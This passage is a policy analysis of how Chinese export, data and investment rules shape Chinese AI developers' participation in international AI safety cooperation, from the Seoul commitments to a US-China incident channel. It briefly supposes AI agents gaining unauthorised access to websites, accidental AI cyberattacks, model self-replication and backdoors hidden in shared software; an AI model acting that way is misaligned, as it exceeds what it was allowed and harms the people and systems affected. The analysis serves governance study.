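Manus fits the argument fairly well. Its funding round came four months after the rule took effect, and the move to Singapore followed. China Money Network says re-incorporating there let the parent company get around the American restrictions. However, Benchmark led the round before the move, so the rule did not keep American money out while the company was in China. It may have made further American investment impossible unless the company moved.

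Some of the reasons Zhou gives for Chinese technology companies setting up abroad are unrelated to Washington. The companies want access to global capital and more freedom from controls on technology exports, data transfers and investment, some of which Beijing imposes. Manus was also turning towards customers abroad, which would have been a commercial reason to leave. This evidence does not show which motive mattered most to its founders.

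The reported instructions to Moonshot and StepFun to turn down American investors complicate Beijing's case. Regulators would have had little reason to issue them if American rules already cut Chinese AI companies off from those investors. Either some American money could still reach the companies lawfully, or the regulators were preparing for a time when it could. Chinese AI developers have also become large without leaving the country, including DeepSeek, which a Chinese hedge fund owns.

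American rules probably helped push Manus out, but one case cannot show how often they have this effect. They also explain the relocation better than they justify the order of April 2026. Moving to raise money did not require Manus to sell itself to Meta, and Beijing objected to the sale. Since the order, founders who stay may need approval for American capital, and Beijing may still claim a say over whom those who leave can sell to. This gives the next founder a reason to incorporate abroad before hiring anyone in China, the opposite of what either government intends its policy to achieve for China.

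### A jointly owned company and an association

For a safety consortium, most of these rules depend on whether the members own something together.

| Arrangement | Review of foreign investment in China | Outbound investment rules |
|---|---|---|
| Research company in Singapore, 20% owned by a Chinese developer | Unlikely to apply, unless the company takes over a Chinese business | Apply |
| Research company in Shanghai with foreign shareholders | Applies if they gain control and the sector counts as important | Do not apply to the Chinese partner's local stake |
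| Association abroad that charges fees and has no shareholders | Does not apply | Mostly do not apply |
| Association abroad whose members hold rights in a shared computing cluster | Does not apply | May apply, because the cluster is a foreign asset |

A member of an ordinary association pays a fee and receives a seat at meetings, confidential information and perhaps a vote, but not ownership or control of a foreign business. A lawyer could argue that "other related rights and interests" covers a seat on the board, but the rest of Article 2 is about investment, and a fee that buys no asset fits that poorly. The Frontier Model Forum's fees should therefore cause no difficulty under Article 2. Its members' exchanges would still be subject to the rules on technology and data.

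According to People's Daily Online (2026), in *我国对外投资新规释放多元主体参与新信号*, the new regulation helps answer several questions, including which rules social organisations should follow when they join international technical cooperation. The Chinese term for social organisations covers bodies such as industry associations and learned societies. Officials may therefore read the regulation more broadly than its definition suggests, at least when a Chinese association joins such cooperation.

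The other reason is Article 25, which applies even without shared ownership. If a foreign organisation discriminates against Chinese investors, or breaks off normal dealings with Chinese companies in breach of market principles, the authorities may forbid people in China to cooperate with it. They may extend the ban to bodies the organisation helped to found or run. On a broad reading, if an American developer cut off a Chinese company to comply with US sanctions, the ban could extend to every association the developer had helped to set up.

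## What Chinese developers and institutes have joined so far

Chinese developers and institutes have joined several international AI safety projects under the existing restrictions. In the known cases they contributed signatures, expert advice and published research, none of which normally requires an export licence. No Chinese developer is known to have given foreign competitors unpublished test results, incident logs or model weights for safety work.

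### Company pledges

#### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul organised by the British and South Korean governments. Zhipu, a Beijing developer now known abroad as Z.ai, was the only Chinese company among them. It signed even though China's government did not sign the ministerial statement adopted at the same summit. The Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI signed the commitments later.

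The signatories promised to define the thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. They were to publish a safety framework explaining this before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. They also agreed to "work toward information sharing", but the commitments do not specify what they must share or with whom.

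Signatories may withhold details that would increase risk or reveal too much sensitive commercial information, but they should still share them with trusted actors, such as their home governments. Zhipu could therefore keep these promises without sending anything non-public out of China, because it could give those details to the Chinese government.

Zhipu has published less than it promised in the Seoul commitments. In its 2025 assessments, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, found no such safety framework from Zhipu. Zhipu does publish some safety results, such as the scores in its 2025 technical report on GLM-4.5 from SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test on topics such as offensive language, health and privacy. These scores provide little information about the severe risks that the Seoul commitments concern.

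The likely reasons for Zhipu's missing framework are that the commitments carry no penalty and that the company had other priorities. Export controls do not explain it, since a safety policy is not restricted technology. Some Western signatories also missed the deadline.

#### Pledges at home

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, DeepSeek and Zhipu, signed safety commitments organised by China's AI Industry Alliance. The state is closely involved in the alliance, because the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry, runs its secretariat.

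The companies promised to set up safety teams, test their models for weaknesses, protect data and be more open about their safety practices. Much of this resembles the Seoul commitments, but the Chinese companies did not promise to stop developing a model whose risks passed a set threshold. In July 2025 the alliance presented an expanded framework that added international cooperation and the prevention of risks from frontier models.

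More of China's leading developers signed the domestic pledge than the Seoul commitments. DeepSeek and Alibaba, for instance, signed only the domestic one. This could be because companies prefer a scheme with official backing, or because the alliance asked them to sign and the organisers in Seoul did not.

#### The European code of practice

Developers can use the European Commission's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The first list of signatories, published in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI but no Chinese developer.

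The code's safety chapter requires more than the Seoul commitments, because developers of the most capable models must send the EU's AI Office documents about their models and report serious incidents. A Chinese signatory might need Beijing's approval to hand over data stored in China. However, companies can comply with the AI Act without signing the code, and Meta also declined to sign. The absence of Chinese signatories is therefore only weak evidence that Chinese law prevented companies from signing.

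### Expert reports and dialogues

Chinese scientists have taken part in most of the main international expert projects on AI safety. Among these, governments have the clearest role in the International AI Safety Report, chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. About 30 countries nominated members of its advisory panel. For the first full edition, published in January 2025, China nominated Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. A researcher from Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety and governance, helped write the report.

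Panel members could comment on drafts, but the independent experts had full discretion over the content. The Chinese government could influence the text through its nominee but could not veto it. The experts reviewed existing research, so Chinese participants did not have to supply unpublished results from Chinese laboratories.

The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities, published in May 2025, came out of a conference hosted by Singapore's government. Researchers from Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences worked on it alongside staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It lists open research problems in assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling systems after deployment. Researchers can agree that these problems need work without revealing much about how their own laboratories are trying to solve them.

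The International Dialogues on AI Safety are private meetings of senior scientists from China and the West. They began in Britain in October 2023 and continued in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai. At the Beijing meeting in March 2024, the participants proposed red lines for AI systems, including copying themselves without human approval and helping to design weapons of mass destruction. In Shanghai in July 2025, they called on developers to give assurances that powerful models are safe before deploying them.

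The Chinese government did not formally negotiate these statements, but some of the Chinese participants advise it. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, for example, has chaired a national committee of experts on AI governance. Foreign scientists also needed visas for the meetings in Beijing and Shanghai. Officials probably knew about the dialogues and tolerated them, even if nobody had to apply for permission to sign a statement.

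The published statements contain only recommendations. The participants presumably said more in private, and a scientist might have described an unpublished experiment without any outsider knowing.

#### Technical work

Yao, Zhang and Xue, all of Tsinghua University, also co-wrote *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* with Bengio, Hinton and others. The paper, published in the journal Science in 2024, proposes research priorities and government measures, and reports no experiments on unreleased models.

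Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, has done more of its own testing. In July 2025 the laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework for managing frontier risks. In a companion report, the laboratory assessed models in seven areas, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, deception and self-replication. Foreign researchers can read the methods and compare the results with their own.

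Neither organisation appears to have published a joint test of an unreleased model with a foreign developer or government institute. Such a test would be much better evidence about the restrictions than another co-written paper, because someone would have had to decide what the foreign partner could see.

Foreign institutes can test many Chinese models without a Chinese partner. In September 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation published an evaluation that compared several DeepSeek models with American models on performance, cost and security. The center ran the DeepSeek models on its own servers from downloaded weights.

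### China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes formed in November 2024 with institutes from Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU. China was not a founding member. In December 2025 the members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

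The network's members have run joint exercises in which they test the same models in several languages and compare the results. A safety consortium might do this kind of practical work. There is no sign that a Chinese institute has taken part as a member. The network's membership does not show whether Beijing would have let one join, because the United States convened the founding meeting and China then had no single body that presented itself as its safety institute.

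Three months later, Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association at the Paris summit. It brings together universities and research institutes, including Tsinghua University, Shanghai AI Laboratory and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology. Its organisers present it as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes.

The association is a coalition rather than a testing agency with its own large laboratory. It gives foreign institutes a point of contact, and its members can contribute research. Its government backing makes it a safer partner for Chinese researchers than a purely foreign group, but it cannot grant export licences or approve transfers of important data.

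### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China first proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, according to Gokce's *29 countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai* (2026). Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026, with Foreign Minister Wang Yi signing for China. The other founders include Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan and Russia, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026).

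WAICO is an independent intergovernmental organisation headquartered in Shanghai. Its founding agreement commits it to promoting international cooperation and governance, and to making AI beneficial, safe and fair. Xi Jinping called it a major move to answer the call of the Global South, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing and told a conference the next day that no handful of countries or companies could govern the technology.

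These aims are broad, and the published accounts describe no power to inspect laboratories, require incident reports or stop a model's release. WAICO's members are states, so a Chinese developer might work on a WAICO project but could not become a member the way OpenAI is a member of the Frontier Model Forum.

MOFCOM has promised easier technology exports among WAICO members, which could make such projects attractive to Chinese companies. WAICO may also be useful for training officials or spreading basic testing methods. But it does not suit a developer that wants to compare findings on dangerous capabilities with its closest competitors, because no member of the Frontier Model Forum is based in any of the five other founding countries that Xinhua named.

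There is no public report of a Chinese developer giving non-public safety material to WAICO. The organisation is less than five months old, so the lack of reports is weak evidence of what will happen later.

China's foreign ministry also objects in principle to smaller groups. After the US and nine other countries signed a declaration on AI in November 2026, spokesperson Mao Ning said countries should not form closed, exclusive circles or draw ideological lines in AI (Yicai, *外交部：各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理 不应当搞封闭排他小圈子*, 2026). She was talking about governments, but her objection would easily apply to an all-American industry body that excluded Chinese companies. It is less clear how Beijing would respond to an industry body that invited them to join.

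### The US-China dialogue and incident channel

The Chinese and US governments held an AI dialogue in September 2026 during trade talks in New York. Vice-Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led it, according to Wallstreetcn's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026). MOFCOM called it the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism, as Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported. Diplomats from the two countries had already met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI.

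After the summit between Trump and Xi later that week, both governments announced a continuing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a bilateral channel to communicate about AI incidents. The White House calls the technology "super intelligence", while China's State Council called it AI in its statement. The White House said the next exchange would take place by November, and the State Council said it would take place in November, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

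Holding the dialogue within the trade talks gives it senior leaders and regular meetings but also exposes it to trade disputes. On 16 November the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and two Chinese ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). MOFCOM, which handles such disputes for China, also licenses technology exports. Chinese officials could therefore bargain over safety cooperation too.

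On 28 September, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said the UN should remain the main channel for global AI governance, though China was willing to continue its dialogue with the US, according to Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026).

#### How the incident channel might work

Bessent described the channel as a direct way for either side to warn the other promptly about serious incidents. He also expected the two governments to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Such an exchange is closer to what a safety consortium does, but "best practices" could mean anything from a published checklist to a working set of dangerous test prompts.

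In mid-November the US and Chinese governments still had not said who would staff the AI incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to require its major AI companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold for alerting each other. He suggested that an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country was a likely trigger.

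Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, expected the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. A government might disclose an accident to avoid a misunderstanding, but it would be very unlikely to give notice of its own attack.

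China's cyber incident reporting rules already provide part of the domestic system Triolo described, though they probably don't cover near misses. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, wants mandatory incident reporting. He said the two countries should align their definitions of an AI accident and decide which incidents to report, according to Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, which relays a South China Morning Post report.

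Even a working channel would carry messages between governments. If a Chinese developer's agent broke into an American company's systems, Beijing would choose which details to pass to Washington, and Washington would choose what to tell American developers. The engineers who could learn most from the incident might receive nothing, or a short summary after several days.

#### The exchange due by November

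It is unclear whether the November exchange took place. The Taiwanese news site UDN reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that both sides had confirmed it for 27 November. Gilad Abiri's opinion article in Caixin on 24 November, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), described the meeting as set for that month but gave no date.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Xi called for closer communication to guard against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control, according to Global Times. Bessent and He did not appear to hold a follow-up meeting on AI at the summit, and the status of both the dialogue and the incident channel was unclear in early December, according to Free Press Journal.

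Bessent said after the Shenzhen meeting that Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, The Straits Times reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. No written statement from the talks includes this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The agreement concerns armed forces and would not help a company share a test result.

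So far the governments have agreed to talk, set up a channel whose workings are unknown and reached an unwritten military understanding. They have not published a joint test, a common definition of an incident or a list of information that companies may exchange. VOA reported that Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, said at a panel discussion that the September results might be close to the most the relationship could support. He still thought dialogue could help both governments understand the risks.

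### Two explanations for the pattern

One explanation is that Beijing allows cooperation it can steer. It founded WAICO, backs the domestic association and controls its side of the talks with Washington. The other is that Chinese scientists and companies have mostly shared public research and made promises, neither of which ever needed permission. Each case can be classified by whether Beijing can steer it and whether it involves only public research and promises.

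| Activity | Beijing's ability to steer it | Non-public technical material known to have left China |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | Low; two foreign governments organised them | None |
| International AI Safety Report | Some, through China's nominee | None |
| Singapore Consensus | Low; Singapore hosted it | None |
| International Dialogues on AI Safety | Some; two meetings were in China | None |
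| WAICO | High; China proposed and hosts it | None |
| US-China incident channel | High; Beijing controls its own messages | None |

The Seoul commitments and the Singapore Consensus are evidence against the idea that Beijing permits only what it can steer. Foreign governments organised both, Chinese participants joined, and no official is known to have stopped them. The same seems true of the joint paper in Science. The second explanation fits public work better.

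The state can still influence public work. Most of the Chinese scientists involved come from universities and institutes that depend on it, and they may need approval to travel abroad when invited. The NeurIPS boycott also shows that official bodies can discourage public scientific exchange, though they were reacting to American sanctions rather than to foreign-run projects in general.

For non-public work, the table does not help distinguish between the two explanations, because its last column is the same in every row. It also does not show that Beijing refused anything. Chinese companies may never have asked to share unpublished material, perhaps because they saw no commercial benefit. Western organisations may also have kept them out, and since January 2025 Zhipu has been on a US trade blacklist, which means American suppliers need a licence to send it technology.

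The most useful evidence would be how officials responded if a Chinese developer asked to send the same unpublished safety evaluation to a WAICO project and to a consortium of American companies. If they quickly approved the first request and refused the second, control over the forum would be the likely reason. If they treated both alike, the content of the evaluation would matter more than who ran the project. The comparison would be imperfect, since officials could reasonably consider an American competitor a greater risk than a government institute in Kazakhstan.

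It would also support the first explanation if officials told a Chinese researcher not to sign a public statement that contained no restricted information, and objected only to its foreign organiser. Several researchers would need to describe such instructions independently, because a single withdrawal could have a personal or commercial cause.

Official statistics could show whether companies are applying for permission at all, but the Cyberspace Administration's figures on data exports do not separate out AI safety. MOFCOM could publish figures for technology licences by purpose and type of recipient, and its proposed automatic licence for joint research would create a natural category. A year of applications and refusals in that category would be better evidence of Beijing's attitude than another year of signed declarations.

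## Which kinds of consortium a Chinese developer could join

A Chinese developer would not need much help from its government to join a consortium that works through public standards or outside testing. It would need approval to share some confidential records, and probably to share code and staff. A jointly owned laboratory abroad that held unpublished weights would probably not get the approvals it needed. All of this assumes that the Western members want the developer to join and that their governments agree.

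The example here is an invented private laboratory in China. It has published the weights of a model with more than 2 trillion parameters, but not the weights of a successor still in training or the safety-training code it uses to teach the model to refuse dangerous requests. Officials have told its chief scientist that she needs travel approval. The laboratory used neither core data nor important data in training, and it does not run critical infrastructure.

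In the table, "yes" means the main activity needs no special permission. "Yes with approval" means the laboratory could plausibly get permission through a known procedure. "Uncertain" means the laboratory needs a permission whose terms officials have not published or defined. "No" is a prediction that officials would refuse, although no rule forbids the arrangement outright.

| Design | Permission needed | Likely obstacle | Answer |
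|---|---|---|---|
| Public standards and published research | None for public material; travel approval for the chief scientist to attend abroad | Her absence from meetings | Yes |
| Testing by outsiders through an API | None under the proposed large-model controls | Testers cannot examine unpublished weights | Yes |
| Confidential exchange of incidents and test results | Contract, certification or security assessment for protected data | Ban on telling foreigners about unpublished software flaws | Yes with approval, for part of the exchange |
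| Joint research with shared code and staff | Interim registration now, a licence under the draft; travel approval | Undefined automatic licence; unpublished travel procedure | Uncertain |
| Jointly owned laboratory holding weights | Registration or licence for the weights; investment filings and perhaps a security review; travel approval | Officials cannot recall the weights | No, if the weights are unpublished and held abroad |

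### Standards, research and outside testing

Public standards are the easiest form of cooperation because members mostly write down what they already know. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) favours this kind of work for rival countries in general. It suggests agreeing on a definition of an AI incident and on who should be told about which incidents. It also suggests common standards for protecting model weights, which members could write without revealing the weights or their security systems.

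The laboratory could contribute published papers and comment on drafts without a licence. If the chief scientist did not get travel approval in time, she could join by video or send a colleague. The laboratory would have to be more careful about publishing something for the first time, because releasing part of its unpublished training code in a proposed standard, for example, could count as an export, although the proposed automatic licence might cover it.

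Outside testers could also query the unreleased successor through an API while its weights stayed in China. Jincheng Tongda & Neal advises AI companies to involve lawyers when designing a product, because how a company delivers a model determines which permissions it needs. A consortium could likewise consult lawyers when it designs a study, and choose API testing wherever that can answer the research question.

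API testing has a further advantage under the rules on software flaws, which restrict what people in China may tell foreign organisations. The rules probably do not bind a tester in London who finds a jailbreak in the Chinese model. The tester could warn every member at once. The laboratory might then have to report the jailbreak to the industry ministry, so the testers should expect their findings to reach the Chinese government.

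The testers would also take a risk, because their questions would arrive on the laboratory's servers. Questions about biological weapons can reveal what foreign experts consider dangerous. Bucknall and colleagues warn that such a test can help someone seeking a dangerous capability measure their progress towards it, and that techniques for getting a model to perform at its best can help a rival improve its own models. They cite early work on secure testing environments that keep the test data private. The testers do not need this protection for the published model, because they can run it on their own machines.

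### Incidents and test results

In a typical month, the laboratory might want to send the other members a table of test scores, a description of a near miss, the full logs of a failed test, and three flaws that its model found in other companies' software.

The scores and the description could normally leave China without permission, and they would be useful even on their own. Public databases of AI incidents rely on news articles, as Bucknall and colleagues point out, so other developers may have no other way to learn of a near miss that never reached the press.

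The laboratory would need to check the logs more closely for users' personal information. If they contained any, it might need a standard contract with each recipient or a security assessment. A wait of several weeks is acceptable for research on why a model failed but far too long for a warning.

The three software flaws would be the hardest to share, because the laboratory could warn only the makers of the software until the flaws became public. Officials can license the laboratory to share its code, but the published rules contain no procedure for asking permission to tell the other members about the flaws.

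It is unsettled whether the same ban covers jailbreaks. If it does, the laboratory could not take part in much of the exchange among the Frontier Model Forum's members.

### Shared code and staff

For now, the laboratory would normally only have to register its safety-training code with MOFCOM before sending it to foreign partners, but the draft would require a licence. If the draft took effect partway through a three-year project, the laboratory could therefore need a licence for any code it sent after that.

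The proposed automatic licence for joint research "using overseas resources" could solve this problem, but it is unclear whether officials would have to grant it. The draft includes a similar arrangement for biomedical research, where The National Law Review notes that "approval still applies". *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China* (2026), a commentary in the state media outlet Global Times, describes the automatic licence as "immediate approval upon filing". Both descriptions suggest that officials would still make a decision, even if quickly.

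Officials could reasonably object to exporting the code, because safety training often makes a model more useful too. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains it to produce the kind they prefer. Code used to train a model to refuse a request for nerve gas may also make it better at following instructions. For the same reason, the American government could object to its companies sending such code to China.

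If the code would still work once everyone knew it, the laboratory could avoid much of this by publishing it lawfully, so that any partner could use it. The United States set a precedent for sharing a simple safety technique in the early 1960s, when it gave the Soviet Union the basic designs of permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation. According to Bucknall and colleagues, the early devices were simple enough to explain without compromising sensitive information about weapons. Similarly, a safety technique that fits in a short paper is a better candidate for sharing than one that depends on the laboratory's whole training system.

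Everyday collaboration would be harder than a single transfer. Programmers usually keep their code in a shared online repository and change it many times a day. If foreign partners can read the repository, each upload of controlled code from China may be an export. The project would need to keep controlled files separate and release them in batches after registration or licensing.

Staff exchanges would also create risks for individual employees. The chief scientist would need travel approval to spend six months with a partner abroad, and a colleague who went instead might later need approval too. The National Law Review suggests that companies reassess their joint research and staff mobility plans because of the new exit rules. An engineer who uploaded the wrong file could face an exit ban even if the employer's process was badly designed.

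### A jointly owned laboratory

If the Chinese laboratory contributed the successor model's weights in exchange for a share in a foreign company, it would be both investing abroad and exporting technology. It would have to comply with the outbound investment rules, possibly pass a security review, and obtain travel approval for some staff. It would also have to register the export of the weights under the current rules, or obtain a licence for it under the revised Catalogue. Each authority could stop the project but could not recover weights already exported.

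Manus is an imperfect precedent because Meta bought the whole company, while the Chinese member of this consortium would keep a share. But both cases involve valuable Chinese technology coming under foreign control. ChinaTalk expects similar deals to require an export licence in future, even if the company moves abroad. Officials would have to value the safety research very highly to approve giving American competitors the weights of an unreleased model.

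The members could instead put the joint laboratory in China, so that the weights never left the country. Foreign-owned AI research in China can produce important work. In 2015, a team at Microsoft Research Asia introduced deep residual networks, which made it practical to train much deeper neural networks. But Bucknall and colleagues note that foreign joint ventures significantly boosted China's technology industry, which helps explain why Western governments are more cautious today. Foreign members would also gain less from a laboratory whose weights they could not examine from home.

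Singapore has become a harder place to host the project's computers. An American rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts exports of advanced AI chips to data centres outside the United States that give companies headquartered in China more than a set amount of computing power. AnJie Broad's *BIS海外云算力限制的适用范围与边界* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance", or about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Exporters also need case-by-case licences to send such chips to Singapore and four other countries, whatever the size of the data centre.

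The American rule depends on where a customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters. A Singapore laboratory with a Chinese minority shareholder might therefore count as a Singapore company. But AnJie Broad warns that the rule may still apply if such a laboratory rents computing power to train a model for a company based in China. Western consent to a joint laboratory would have to cover the chips it uses.

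None of the export problems would arise if the laboratory held only published weights, but the members would have little need for a jointly owned company to hold them, since anyone can download them.

### How the rules compare with research on cooperation between rivals

Bucknall and colleagues judge areas of cooperation by four risks:

- The work could advance dangerous AI abilities worldwide.
- It could help a rival more than it helps the country that shares.
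- It could reveal sensitive information about something else, such as the defences of a power grid.
- It could give a partner the chance to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

They therefore consider shared protocols and research on verification less difficult than shared infrastructure and evaluations, though they do not advise against either of these. Verification here means checking a claim about an AI system, such as how much computing power a developer used to train it.

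The Chinese rules produce a somewhat different order from Bucknall and colleagues' ranking because they depend mainly on what leaves the country and who receives it. Protocols are easy under both. Bucknall and colleagues consider evaluations riskier, but a Chinese developer can allow many of them through an API without a licence. They rate verification as easy, though some of it would require chip-design technology that would need a licence under the draft. They leave the effect of countries' domestic technology policies to future research, so their ranking cannot predict what Beijing would permit.

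Later work has concentrated on verification. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues that verification allows countries to coordinate even when they distrust each other. One of its three policy goals is to verify that model evaluation results are authentic. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) adds that countries have a reason to develop such methods together, since all of them benefit from a common standard. It cites the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which the United States and the Soviet Union tested seismic methods for checking compliance with a treaty limiting nuclear tests.

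Verification would suit the Chinese laboratory well if it could replace disclosure. The laboratory could show that it had run an agreed test on the successor and obtained the reported score, without sending the logs abroad. But an inspection can also expose secrets, which *Against racing to AGI* (2025), drawing on Bucknall and colleagues, calls a central impediment to many forms of verification. The paper argues that researchers need methods that confirm compliance while revealing as little else as possible.

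*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes building such a method into AI chips. The mechanism would act as a trusted third party, confirming that a developer had kept to a rule without revealing the developer's model to the other side. The design would be open source so that both countries could inspect it. Publishing the design would also help with Chinese export rules, because the draft exempts AI technology that is already public. But the mechanism is meant for future chips, so a consortium could not rely on it now.

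Even perfect verification would only confirm what a developer chose to claim. Checking a developer's test scores, for example, would not reveal an incident the developer had hidden. A consortium that wants early warnings still needs its members to report incidents voluntarily.

### Can the laboratory promise to share?

Companies share sensitive findings partly because they expect others to do the same. A Chinese laboratory cannot promise this, because officials decide part of what it may send. If the other members shared their findings first and permission never came, they would get nothing in return.

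Suppose the laboratory wants to make 20 disclosures a year that need permission, and officials approve each with a probability of 90%, independently of the others. They would approve 18 on average, but all 20 in only about 12% of years. The laboratory could therefore be a valuable member and still, in most years, break a promise to share everything.

The approval rate for AI safety material is unknown, but the Cyberspace Administration's figures for important data suggest it could be below 90%. Officials would also be more likely to refuse the disclosures that other members most need, such as details of an attack that works against critical infrastructure, because they have the most reason to stop those.

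If the laboratory stayed silent, the other members could not tell whether it had found nothing, officials had refused permission, or the company was using the rules as an excuse to protect its secrets. This could damage trust even if the laboratory behaved honestly.

The laboratory could instead make smaller promises that it can keep. It could guarantee API access and regular test scores, and agree to apply within a week for permission to share anything else. It could also tell the members how many findings it was waiting to release, unless officials objected to that as well. The Western members could then decide how much of their own most sensitive material to release, and when, based on what they had received.

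Permission can also end, because the ministries can tighten the Catalogue suddenly. MOFCOM's spokesperson also promised to remove outdated technology from it as the field develops, according to ITHome. That would mainly lift restrictions on material about older models, which is less useful to a consortium trying to anticipate new dangers.

#### Is approved participation more durable?

State approval may also make a Chinese member more reliable. A Western company can leave a voluntary forum whenever its managers change their minds. A Chinese company with written permission can show it to officials who question its foreign contacts, and the ministry that granted it would have to explain a reversal. Data-export approvals last three years and cover repeated exports, so the laboratory could plan around one.

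This argument is plausible but untested, since no Chinese developer is known to have received such a permission for safety work. It is weaker for technology licences, because the laboratory would have to apply again whenever the technology changed. Approval from MOFCOM also would not bind the officials who control travel or data, so even if a consortium had a valid licence for the code, officials could still stop the scientist who understands it from travelling.

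American members of a consortium are also subject to their own government's restrictions. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received an export control directive to block all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from two of its models, according to Mint's *Anthropic ‘abruptly’ disables Fable 5, Mythos 5*. The company responded by disabling both models for every customer. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the directive the first known American use of export control powers against a particular frontier model on national security grounds.

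Anthropic said the government was concerned about a possible jailbreak but had not supplied detailed written support for its position. *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) reported on 1 July that the company had restored access after the Commerce Department lifted the controls without ever explaining them. A consortium testing these models with a foreign partner would have had to stop that evening and wait for up to 19 days. An American company might also hesitate to tell others about a jailbreak if its government could respond this way.

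The Anthropic case weakens the claim that only Chinese members are unreliable, because the American government interrupted access to particular models and later restored it. A Chinese laboratory faces the same kind of sudden order, but also needs permission in advance for several kinds of disclosure. A fair consortium agreement would allow any member to suspend its contribution if its government orders it to, though the Chinese member would probably need this clause more often.

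### Testing the remedies

#### Remote attendance

Video calls would let a chief scientist who cannot travel join standards meetings and discuss results already cleared for export, but not work on restricted code.

The laboratory could also run the partners' test on the unpublished model and send back only the scores. The partners would have to trust that the laboratory ran the test honestly, which is one reason research on verifying evaluations is useful. They would also have to check that American rules allowed them to send the test.

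#### Meetings in China or Singapore

Meeting in China solves the chief scientist's travel problem, but the developer might still need an export licence, since the Catalogue may also apply to technology that a foreigner receives inside China. Western companies might also be unwilling to bring their most sensitive findings.

Singapore is politically easier for both sides, but meeting there does not remove the need for travel approval. Members could alternate between the two countries, meeting in China so that people who cannot travel can attend, and in Singapore for material the Western companies prefer not to take into China.

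#### A standing licence for safety research

A standing licence would cover a class of material for several years instead of a single export. MOFCOM could base it on the proposed automatic licence for joint research. To be useful, it would have to name the permitted recipients, allow repeated transfers and let the laboratory negotiate without first obtaining a letter of intent.

The four risks that Bucknall and colleagues describe could help officials decide what a licence should cover. Methods for testing whether a model gives false or biased answers carry little risk. Tests for offensive hacking carry more, and techniques for getting the best performance out of a model could help competitors. A licence that covered only the low-risk material would be easy to approve but would leave out much of what a safety consortium is meant to discuss.

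The licence would solve the commitment problem only for the items it lists. The laboratory could promise to share any of them, and the other members would know in advance what to expect. MOFCOM could not use the licence to override the rules on personal information, software flaws or travel, so the government would need to coordinate several authorities to make it a general permission for safety research.

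#### A state institute as go-between

The developer could give its findings to a Chinese institute, such as Shanghai AI Laboratory, which would then deal with foreign partners. The transfer to the institute would involve no export. The institute could also combine reports from several companies, so that foreign members learned about a type of failure without knowing whose model had failed.

Western developers already work with government institutes in a similar way. In December 2024, the American and British AI safety institutes published the results of their joint pre-release test of OpenAI's o1 model. A Chinese institute could run the same test on the Chinese laboratory's next model and compare results with its foreign counterparts without the weights leaving China.

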